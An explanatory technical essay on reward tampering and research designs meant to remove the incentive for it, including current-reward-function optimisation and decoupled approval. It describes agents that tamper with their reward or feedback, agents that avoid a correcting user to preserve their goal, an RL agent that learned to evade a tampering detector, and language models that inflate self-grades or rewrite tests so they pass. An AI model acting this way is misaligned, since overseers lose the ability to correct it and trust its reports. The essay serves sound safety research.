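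Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran an experiment on a similar grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player can change the rules by pushing around the words that set them. This time the reward function correctly rewarded diamonds at first, but the grid held more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to get more reward by pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks. The researchers compared it with an agent that judged its plans by the reward function in place when it chose them. The standard agent earned more reward but was much worse at collecting diamonds, so anyone comparing the two by reward alone would have preferred the wrong agent.

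### Judging the future by the current function

The second agent in that experiment used current-reward-function optimisation. At step $k$ of an episode that ends at step $m$, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

which judges each state by the function in place when that state arrives. An agent that optimises the current function instead maximises the expected value of

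$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Only one subscript has changed. The agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and evaluates them all with $\Theta_k$, the function in place when it chooses. It can't influence $\Theta_k$, which is set before it acts, and the later functions no longer appear in the sum. The recommender would therefore apply the counting program as it stood before the article went out. The partisan article would then score 0.55, so the recommender would show the balanced one.

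For this, the agent must be able to find out what reward the current function would give in a state it has only imagined, which Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call query access. They believe that most algorithms that plan with a model of the world would be fairly easy to convert, and that algorithms without such a model may be harder. For their own agent, which had no model, they trained one value function to predict rocks in the goal area and another to predict diamonds. The agent maximised whichever one matched the current reward word. This worked for two kinds of object, but a reward function that could take many forms would presumably need something more general.

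The idea predates its name. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that a rewrite of the utility function must be useful according to the current one. Everitt and colleagues also trace the method to Daniel Dewey and to Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey objected to reward maximisation because an agent whose goal is reward doesn't share human goals. He proposed an agent that applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant observe that a reward-maximising agent works against every strategy for preventing tampering, and that this problem doesn't arise with Dewey's kind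 of agent.

Whether the incentive to tamper with the reward disappears depends on exactly how the agent evaluates its actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess program that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain command. The paper compares three ways the agent could evaluate the command, under the extreme assumption that an agent can change itself in any way at any time.

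- An agent that judges each future by the function it will have then does best to type the command.
- An agent that uses its current function, but ignores how a change would affect its later moves, is indifferent. It assigns the same value to every self-modification, including the ones that would ruin its play.
- An agent that uses its current function and predicts its later moves correctly doesn't type the command, because afterwards it would no longer try to win.

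Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the last of these agents makes only harmless modifications, meaning that the agent still acts optimally by its original function afterwards. Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of the indifferent agent.

### Planning for a changed function, or ignoring it

Later reward functions no longer appear in the sum, but they still determine what the agent does later. The agent acts on $\Theta_1$ at step 1 and on $\Theta_2$ at step 2. If the reward function switches from rewarding rocks to rewarding diamonds, the agent may push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such self-contradictory behaviour time-inconsistent (TI), and distinguish agents that take it into account from agents that don't.

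A TI-considering agent predicts that a different function would make it act differently. Its diagram treats the decision at each step as belonging to a separate agent, and contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

where $R_3$ is the reward as judged by $\Theta_1$. Through this path, the agent can gain by keeping its later decisions on its present objective, so it has an incentive to preserve its reward function. This agrees with Omohundro's argument from 2008 that agents tend to protect their goals. On the grid, the TI-considering agent keeps off the number tiles, as the designers want. But it also walks around the user, and then it collects rocks. Strictly, it needs to preserve only the behaviour. It would have no objection to a function that doubled every reward, because the same policies would remain optimal.

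A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if it would keep using the current reward function to choose actions for the rest of the episode. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same technique to make agents indifferent to interruption. In the diagram of this agent's objective, the later functions have no arrows into the later actions, so no path runs from $A_1$ through $\Theta_2$ to a reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to change or preserve the function. On the grid, it doesn't avoid the user or visit the number tiles. The user's tile is next to the agent's starting point, so the agent walks over it, has its function corrected and collects diamonds.

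The TI-ignoring agent is also simpler to program. It predicts the states that each policy would produce, adds up their rewards under the current reward function and takes the first action of the best policy. It never has to predict a reward function. The TI-considering agent has to start from the last step, work out what it would do there under each possible reward function, and reason backwards to the present. Some standard learning algorithms may behave like one type or the other without being designed to, so designers can't assume they know which type they have.

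The distinction makes no difference when the horizon is one step. The path through the agent's later action ends in a reward beyond that horizon, so a myopic agent that judges by the current reward function has no incentive to resist correction, even if it can predict what the correction will do. Myopia alone isn't enough, as the article with the script showed.

### Three assumptions

These results depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues state the requirements as three assumptions about the reward function, and not every agent needs all of them.

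For both types of agent, the reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It isn't private if others can read it and respond to it. The agent might then rewrite the function to convince them that it would cooperate. The recommender's counting program may not be private either. If publishers watch how the program counts and write their articles accordingly, changing the program changes which articles the recommender can show.

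Both types also need the reward function to be state-based, meaning that the reward for a step may depend on the state at that step, but not on which reward function is in place by then. Designers could break this assumption by penalizing every change to the reward function in order to discourage tampering. The agent would then gain by preventing changes, including the user's corrections. Everitt, Filan and colleagues considered punishing self-modification in 2016 but decided against it, because it was unnecessary for the agent that predicts its later moves and because a penalty that spared all the useful modifications would be hard to write.

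Only the TI-considering agent needs its reward function to be uninformative, meaning it reveals nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent may alter the function just to see how the user reacts. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem if its calculation assumes that it won't look at its later reward functions.

Everitt and colleagues expect that many real situations won't fully meet the assumptions. They recommend judging case by case how far each assumption fails and what the consequences are.

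### A constructed case

A small example with invented numbers shows why the agents choose differently. An agent has three steps left. Its current reward function gives +1 for each rock it delivers and −1 for each diamond, and each delivery counts once. It can follow one of three plans.

- Pass the user. This is the direct route and leaves time for three deliveries, but after the first one the user reverses the function, so that diamonds pay +1 and rocks −1.
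- Avoid the user. The detour leaves time for two deliveries, and the function stays as it is.
- Tamper. This leaves time for one delivery, but a rock then pays 5.

| Agent | Pass the user | Avoid the user | Tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 2 | **5** |
| TI-considering | −1 | **2** | 1 |
| TI-ignoring | **3** | 2 | 1 |

The standard agent counts whatever reward it will receive. If it passes the user, it delivers a rock and then two diamonds, each of which earns +1 when delivered. If it tampers, a single rock earns 5, which is more than that total, so it tampers.

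The TI-considering agent predicts the same deliveries but evaluates them with the current reward function. If it passed the user, its rock would be worth +1 and the two diamonds −1 each, for a total of −1. Tampering would get it a single rock, worth only +1. Its best option is to avoid the user.

The TI-ignoring agent also evaluates outcomes with the current reward function, but assumes that it will keep delivering rocks. It therefore takes the direct route, expecting a total reward of 3. This prediction is wrong because the agent delivers diamonds after the correction.

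Which agent serves the user best depends on whether the correction was right.

| Agent | What it delivers | Value if the correction was right | Value if the original function was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 rock | −1 | 1 |
| TI-considering | 2 rocks | −2 | 2 |
| TI-ignoring | 1 rock, 2 diamonds | 1 | −1 |

Everitt and colleagues argue that designers should prefer the TI-considering agent if they mainly want to protect the reward function from accidents, and the TI-ignoring agent if they mainly want to be able to change it. Being able to change it seems more important early in a system's development, when the first reward function is probably wrong somewhere.

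The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction here only because the user is on its route. Suppose the user stood off to one side, so that a visit left time for two deliveries and going straight past left time for three. The agent would expect 2 from the visit and 3 from going past, so it would go past. It has no incentive to avoid the user or to seek the user out.

### Learning what the user intends

An agent that planned for corrections might be willing to make that detour, but it could also steer what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out conditions under which some agents that learn their values have a motive to influence which ones they end up with. To prevent this, designers can try to make the learning process uninfluenceable, which means that the agent's actions don't change the reward function the process is expected to produce. Everitt and colleagues describe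 two ways to do so.

In direct learning, the rewards depend on the intended function $\Theta_*$. The agent can't observe this function, so it starts with a probability for each candidate and updates these using data from the user, such as instructions, demonstrations or ratings. According to the forum post *value learners and wireheading*, Dewey's similar design blocks ordinary tampering because the update is an abstract calculation and not a physical process. The agent can still influence the data, but every path from the data to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, so the data can help it only by informing those actions. Under versions of the three assumptions adapted to the data, the only incentive the agent can have to influence the data is to make it more informative about what the user intends. On the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user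 as soon as it can.

In the constructed case with the user off to one side, the agent might think there is a 40 per cent chance that the user wants diamonds and a 60 per cent chance that the user wants rocks. A rock delivery is then worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ in expectation. If the agent goes straight past the user, it makes three such deliveries, worth 0.6 in total. If it visits the user, it makes one delivery worth 0.2, learns what the user wants, and makes another worth 1, for a total of 1.2. So it visits, unlike the TI-ignoring agent. If it were 99 per cent sure that the user wanted rocks, visiting would be worth 1.98 and going past would be worth 2.94, so it would not visit.

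To learn what the user intends from the data, the agent needs to know how likely the user is to say each thing given each possible intention. It can't learn these probabilities from experience, because it never observes the intended reward function or the resulting rewards, so the designers have to specify them. One proposal assumes that users mostly choose actions that serve their aims, with some randomness, but this doesn't describe data that the agent has corrupted. If the designers get the probabilities wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

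An incentive to gather information can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Direct learning also assumes that the agent can't change what the user intends. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent like Dewey's could be motivated to give people a drug that made its job easier. If "intended" means whatever people want at the time, a causal path runs from the agent's actions, through people, to the intended function.

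The other approach is the counterfactual reward function. The designers pick a safe policy that influences the user as little as possible. The agent works out which reward function it would have ended up with under that policy and uses it to judge its actual behavior. This resembles a path-specific objective with a policy baseline, where the protected variable is the reward function. The agent's actions can't affect what would have happened under the safe policy, so the only incentive it can have to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

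On the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that following this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it collects diamonds. In the constructed case where the user is on the direct route, it would deliver three diamonds, worth 3 if the correction was right and −3 if it was mistaken.

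The designers don't have to specify how users express their intentions, provided the causes of corrections are stable enough for the agent to learn them. But the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, and both kinds of learning can take a lot of computation. However, an agent that allows for several possible future reward functions may be more careful about side effects that one of them would penalise.

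Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn in one of these ways but be TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to resist.

A programmer could easily undo direct learning without noticing, by having the agent judge all future states by its current best guess at the intended function. Such an agent is TI-ignoring, because it ignores everything it would learn later.

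### Tampering with the inputs

None of this stops the script that sends the counting program a fake click. The recommender would apply the current program to the clicks it expected the program to receive, including the fake one, so the partisan article would score 1.55 again.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) presents the general form of the problem as a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its own inputs in any way. The paper compares agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge, and finds that the box undermines the utility functions of all but the knowledge-seeking agent. Everitt and colleagues give a more everyday example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived and stops driving.

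Everitt and colleagues add a variable $\Theta^O_t$ for the relationship between the actual state of the environment and the reward function's observation of it, $O_t$. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ shows that the agent may have an incentive to influence this relationship. Some influence is harmless, such as when an agent changes what it sees by turning its head. Tampering means pushing the relationship outside the range the designers intended.

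In the grid for this problem, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function uses the same view. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to this view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four parts of the view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. A fifth picture would make them all fall off. The pictures make it harder for the agent to find its way. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could block that camera and keep its own view clear, so separate sensors can strengthen the incentive to tamper.

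Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is a history-based reward function, which takes every action and observation so far as input, so its rewards can depend on what the agent has done. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, the function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. On this grid, it would reward an agent that took one step up, walked right and then stopped. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who could write it could more easily program the policy directly. A useful function would have to detect success by any route, which is much harder when the agent can influence the evidence. History-based rewards also don't prevent the agent from tampering with the function, since the original function can't penalise anything after the agent has replaced it.

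Hibbard suggested basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that plans with a predictive model keeps an internal summary of its observations, called its belief state, which the reward function can take as input. Taping a picture to the lens changes what the agent sees, but needn't change where it believes the diamonds are. Because the picture can come off, keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict future observations.

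This moves the problem to the predictive model. Suppose one model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour when used with the updated one, although nothing in the world has changed. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its model, just as it may with its reward function, and so may resist further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the model, assuming that the reward function is fixed, the model is private and the agent won't treat later models as evidence about the world.

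Even then, the reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly. If it misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can gain by getting into a situation that produces them. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, or its beliefs won't contain that information. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to find out whether histories or beliefs make better inputs in practice. They show that TI-ignoring agents with belief-based rewards can avoid both kinds of tampering incentive under their assumptions. Their evidence that such agents do the right thing, however, comes from reasoning about small grids.

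### Tampering and lasting effects

Changes to a reward function can easily outlast an episode. If a script in an article rewrites the program that counts clicks, the program adds a false click in every later session, even if the recommender never shows that article again. If designers use those counts to train the next recommender, its training data will include the false clicks.

A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to cause or prevent damage to its reward function. If the user on the direct route in the constructed case were replaced with a faulty switch that reverses a correct reward function, the agent's three plans would still be worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, so it would take the direct route and trip the switch. A TI-considering agent would avoid the switch. The designers of a TI-ignoring agent therefore have to protect the reward function themselves. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation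 or encryption would indefinitely stop an agent with an incentive to get through, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Guarding against accidents is easier, and ordinary barriers may be enough when the agent has no incentive to tamper.

Protecting an objective from tampering doesn't correct it if it is wrong. On the grid, the TI-considering agent protects its reward function perfectly and fills the goal area with rocks. Carroll and colleagues see a similar weakness in judging everything by a person's initial preferences, an approach they associate with this line of work. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that keeps acting on his initial preferences urges him into poetry and keeps him there, even as he comes to hate it. Measuring his preferences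 again from time to time might not help if the system has entrenched them, because he could confirm what it had taught him to want.

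## Training on decoupled approval

Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't help if the agent can corrupt the data from which its designers derive the current function. For example, a personal assistant that trains on its user's satisfaction ratings can earn better ratings by being more useful or by making the user easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to ask how an agent can learn an objective when it can influence every channel through which people describe that objective. The paper proposes training the agent on an overseer's approval of a query action, which the algorithm samples independently of the action the agent takes.

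### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

The formal setting is a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, which comes from a companion paper, *REALab* (2020). At step $t$ the agent sends the user a query $K_t$, and the user replies with feedback $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$. The agent sees only

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),$$

where $c$ is the corruption function. The corruption depends on the new state $S_{t+1}$, which the agent's action has helped to bring about, so an action can corrupt the feedback from the same step. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent always asks about the action it takes and the user replies with its reward.

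If $c$ could be anything, learning would be hopeless. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for an earlier version of the problem in which the feedback consists of rewards. Its example is a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot cannot tell which reward is false, the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

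The proof generalises this. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every possible world then has a counterpart where each true reward $r$ is replaced by $1-r$ and a different corruption keeps the observations the same. The agent must behave identically in both worlds, and over $t$ steps its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. An agent's regret is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible in its world. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

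Uesato and colleagues therefore restrict the corruption to

$$c(s,k,d) = d + c_s .$$

The offset $c_s$ can depend on the state, and therefore on what the agent has done, but not on which action the user is rating. For example, a button might add ten points to whatever rating comes next. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

### Approval

Approval $\delta(s,a)$ is an overseer's rating of a proposed action $a$ in state $s$, and it includes the overseer's view of the action's long-term consequences. If the overseer prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ in state $s$, then $\delta(s,a_1) > \delta(s,a_2)$. Since the rating already covers the future, the agent does not need to add up later ratings, and the designers can train it with $\gamma = 0$.

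Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would rate highest on reflection. He compares this with writing down a utility function and building an agent to maximise it. A later forum post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains that the idea is appealing because such an agent would not lie to its supervisors, since they would not want it to. The post adds that this "sounds much simpler than it is".

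Approval can also deter lasting harm that occurs beyond the agent's short horizon. An overseer who expects a partisan article to shift readers' opinions can give it a low rating today, even if it would get the most clicks. The agent still optimises a single step, and any foresight comes from the overseer.

### Why myopic approval still rewards tampering

The obvious way to train on approval is to ask about the action the agent has just taken, so that $K_t = A_t$. The agent then sees the rating $\delta(S_t,A_t) + c_{S_{t+1}}$, and its best action in state $s$ is the one that maximises

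$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{S_{t+1}} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\big].$$

In the diagram, the path $A_t \to S_{t+1} \to \tilde D_{t+1}$ runs from the action through the corruption to the rating within one step, so setting $\gamma = 0$ does not remove it. If the offset is large enough, the agent prefers an action that corrupts its own rating over one the overseer likes.

One solution is for the agent to describe each action to the overseer and wait for a rating before acting, so that the action can't corrupt its own rating. But a person would then have to respond at every step of training. Decoupled approval is meant to give similar protection while letting overseers rate queries later.

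### Rating one action and taking another

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ to make highly rated actions more likely. The decoupled version does the following at each step.

1. The agent observes the state $s$.
2. The algorithm draws an action $a$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$, and separately draws a query $k$ from the same distribution.
3. The agent takes action $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
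4. The overseer rates $k$, and the agent receives $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
5. The algorithm changes the parameters to $\theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

The gradient in the last line points in the direction that makes $k$ more probable, and the rating determines how far the parameters move. The action $a$ gets no direct credit for the rating. Setting $k = a$ in the second line would give the ordinary coupled algorithm.

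The main proposition is that the offset has no effect on the expected update. To prove it, split the observed rating into its two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last term is a product of two expectations because $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, which is independent of $k$ once the state and the policy are fixed. The second of these expectations is zero, because the probabilities of all possible queries always add up to one:

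$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

The remaining term is the update that uncorrupted approval would give. The proof fails for the coupled algorithm, where $c_{s'}$ and the gradient depend on the same action.

For decoupled approval to work, the overseer only has to rate a tampering action as a poor way of doing the task, and doesn't have to recognise it as tampering. The result concerns the average update, and individual updates can still be noisy. It also doesn't show that a neural network trained this way ends up with the best policy. For one simple kind of policy, a mixture of two fixed policies whose proportions the algorithm adjusts, Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update never reduces approval. They call this property an aligned update incentive. It describes what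 the learning algorithm reinforces, whereas an instrumental control incentive describes what an optimal agent could gain from influencing.

### A constructed case

Suppose an agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating of whichever action the overseer rates. With coupled feedback, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so training reinforces tampering.

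Let $p$ be the probability that the agent tampers. With decoupled feedback, a query about work gets an average rating of $1 + 10p$, and a query about tampering gets $10p$. When $p = 0.5$, for example, the averages are 6 and 5. Work is always rated 1 higher than tampering, the same margin as in the true approval.

Now suppose that tampering raises only its own rating, to 10. Uesato and colleagues call such an action self-aggrandizing. A query about work always gets 1. A query about tampering gets 10 if the agent happens to tamper on the same step and 0 otherwise, for an average of $10p$. Training therefore reinforces tampering once $p$ exceeds 0.1.

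| Feedback | Tampering probability | Average rating of work | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled, every rating raised by 10 | Any | 1 | **10** |
| Decoupled, every rating raised by 10 | 0.5 | **6** | 5 |
| Decoupled, only tampering's rating raised | 0.5 | 1 | **5** |
| Decoupled, only tampering's rating raised | 0.05 | **1** | 0.5 |
| Decoupled, every rating replaced by 10 | 0.5 | **5.5** | 5 |

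With a self-aggrandizing action, the outcome depends on the starting policy. If $p$ starts below 0.1, the expected update makes tampering rarer, which lowers its average rating further. If $p$ starts above 0.1, the expected update makes tampering more common, which raises its average rating. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could still hold if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions at each step, but they leave the proof to future work.

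In the last row, tampering replaces every rating with 10. Work still leads by $1-p$, even though this isn't an additive offset. The lead disappears as $p$ approaches 1, because almost no genuine ratings get through.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of the rating of each action in each state, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The decoupled version moves the query's estimate partway towards the observed rating. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with a finite table of states and actions and the same kind of offset, the difference between any two actions' estimates in a state converges to the difference in their true approval. The estimates may be too high, but they eventually rank the actions correctly.

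The proof requires an importance-sampling correction, which divides the size of each update by the probability of making that query. It is needed because the policy that chooses the actions also influences the queries, and that policy changes during training. Suppose the agent in the constructed case tampers 90 per cent of the time during one half of training and 10 per cent during the other, and its queries follow the same probabilities. Tampering again adds 10 to every rating. Most queries about tampering then come from the half when the agent usually tampers, so their ratings average 8.2. Most queries about work come from the other half, so their ratings average 2.8. Tampering looks better over the whole of training, even though work has the higher expected rating within each half.

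The correction gives rare queries more weight, so both halves count equally in each action's average. The averages are then 6 for work and 5 for tampering. Policy gradients don't need a separate correction because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ equals $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, which already divides by the query's probability.

Uesato and colleagues tested this on a problem with the same approvals and offset as the constructed case, running each algorithm 100 times from random initial estimates. The estimates favoured the desired action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 runs of the full algorithm, 15 runs of the version without the correction, and none of the runs of coupled Q-learning.

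A causal influence diagram could easily fail to show this problem. If the query is the decision node, no path runs from it through the tampering to the rating, so there is no incentive to tamper by the path criterion. Yet the uncorrected algorithm often learns to tamper, because the policy is a common cause of the query and the action. The corrected and uncorrected algorithms train on the same feedback function, so the objective alone doesn't determine which policy the agent learns. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues analyse the learning algorithm instead of assuming that the agent maximises a known utility.

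### The Unlock Door experiment

REALab is a platform for simulated 3D worlds in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects it can move. In the experiments, the feedback value depends on the distance between a base block and an offset block. Moving the offset block corrupts the feedback for the next step, while moving the base block corrupts it for every later step.

In the Unlock Door task, an agent in a large room collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

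The researchers first trained a "non-embedded" agent, which received the true rewards directly instead of through the blocks. They then used its value estimates as the approval signal for the other agents. This simulated overseer was not designed to penalize tampering. They counted an episode as tampered with if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
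|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Non-embedded | 6% | 14.8 |

The non-embedded agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate was presumably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often, but the decoupled Q-learning agent tampered twice as often, possibly because the correction works less well with neural networks than with tables.

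These figures are averages over only two random seeds, but the tampering rates varied by less than 3 per cent between seeds for all agents except the standard ones, whose rates varied by 20 per cent across three seeds. Decoupling's effect on tampering therefore looks real. The policy-gradient agents' returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to show a difference, since returns could vary by up to 1 between seeds.

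Much of the improvement over standard RL came from approval training even without decoupling. Agents trained on coupled approval didn't seek out blocks to move, because a myopic agent gains nothing from creating a later opportunity to tamper, but they did tamper when their route to the apples took them past a block. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the researchers trained the overseer to disapprove of tampering, and all the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling.

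Myopia may protect less when a single action covers more steps. For example, one action might instruct a lower-level controller to carry out a long series of movements, which could include both finding the blocks and moving them.

The tampering detector was a trained neural network. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when it detected possible tampering and ended the episode if its confidence exceeded 50 per cent. The detector caught all tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46 per cent of episodes. Adding the detector to the non-embedded agent, which had no incentive to evade it, reduced tampering from 6 to 2 per cent. Detection therefore seems more useful for preventing accidental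 tampering than for restraining an agent that gains by tampering.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalties stopped the reward hacks that a monitor detected, but the models still learned the hacks the monitor missed.

### When the rater changes for good

A lasting corruption doesn't always interfere with decoupled approval. If moving the base block adds 10 to all later ratings, work gets 11 and tampering gets 10, and the expected update is the same as before. The agent has no incentive to cause or repair this offset.

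The damage can still matter to anyone who relies on the size of the ratings. A company that released a system once its average approval reached 8 would release this one too early. Uesato and colleagues found a related problem in imitation agents, which received a demonstrator's actions as numbers stored in the blocks. A constant offset turned these into the wrong actions, and the agents' returns fell to roughly a half or a quarter of their level with secure feedback.

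Cancellation fails when the agent changes what a rater prefers. Suppose a panel of raters gives a recommender's balanced articles a 1 and its partisan articles a 0. Reading partisan articles permanently changes some raters' preferences, and they then give partisan articles a 3 and balanced ones still a 1. If a fraction $q$ of the panel has changed, partisan articles average $3q$ and balanced ones average 1, so training reinforces partisan articles once $q$ exceeds one third.

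Sampling the query independently doesn't help here, because the converted members prefer partisan articles whichever article the recommender has just shown. In the earlier case of the self-aggrandizing action, tampering lost its advantage whenever the agent tampered rarely enough, but here the panel stays changed even if the recommender stops showing partisan articles. An untrained recommender that picks articles at random might convert a third of the panel before it learns to avoid partisan ones. It would then learn to prefer them, even though it never had an incentive to convert anyone.

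Uesato and colleagues suggest that the personal assistant might make its user more inclined to give high ratings, or give the user preferences that simple rules can describe. Raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change the expected update. But simpler preferences change which actions get the best ratings, and decoupling doesn't protect against that.

### What the overseer has to foresee

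Decoupling protects the rating from the action, but the rating can still be wrong if the overseer doesn't foresee the action's long-term effects. An overseer who doesn't know that partisan articles shift opinions will rate them by their immediate clicks, and the recommender will learn to show them. The theory assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough to give the highest approval to the action with the best long-term return. In the experiments, the overseer was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so its ratings reflected long-term return much better than designers could normally expect.

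Decoupling can make the overseer's task harder. Overseers can watch the results of an action the agent takes, but they have to imagine the results of a queried action that it doesn't take. Uesato and colleagues suggest letting overseers rate meaningful choices, such as where a robot should go, instead of individual motor commands. They also point to proposals in which AI systems help the overseer, including debate, where the task is set up to make judging easier.

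Another difficulty is that the best action for a perfect agent may be a bad one for an agent still in training. For example, a shortcut along a cliff is a good idea only if the agent won't slip later. Ideally, the overseer would rate each action according to what the current policy will do afterwards, and update the ratings as the policy improves. The experiments instead used ratings that assumed the agent would act optimally afterwards.

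The amount of feedback needed is a further obstacle. Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned a bowling game and simple *Minecraft* levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so much less feedback might be enough.

Designers could train a model to supply the approval, but that model would need foresight too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a small grid world, using a method from *MONA* (2025) that combines a short horizon with far-sighted approval. The best agent with a learned overseer never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for an agent with perfect approval. Heath's training runs were very short, and he attributes the gap to agents that hadn't learned enough.

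### Language models

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of decoupled approval on a language model. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes the closest experiment, in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, performed tasks and then graded their own answers. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

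When Llama was rewarded with the grade it gave itself, its reward on a summarisation task rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average. When the reward ignored the grades, the gap was still about 0.55, which means that much of the overconfidence had another cause. Africa and Ting call this second arrangement decoupling, but it replaces the corruptible feedback with a secure measure, whereas the decoupled approval of Uesato and colleagues is supposed to work without one.

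The method would be hard to apply where computers score a model's output by running it. In a test environment described in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model writes code and can rewrite the tests that evaluate that code, for example by replacing checks with print statements that always pass. To use decoupled approval, the designers could sample a second program as the query, but if they ran that program to score it, it could rewrite the tests and its tampering would affect its own rating. The overseer would have to judge the query without running it, or run it where it couldn't tamper with the score.

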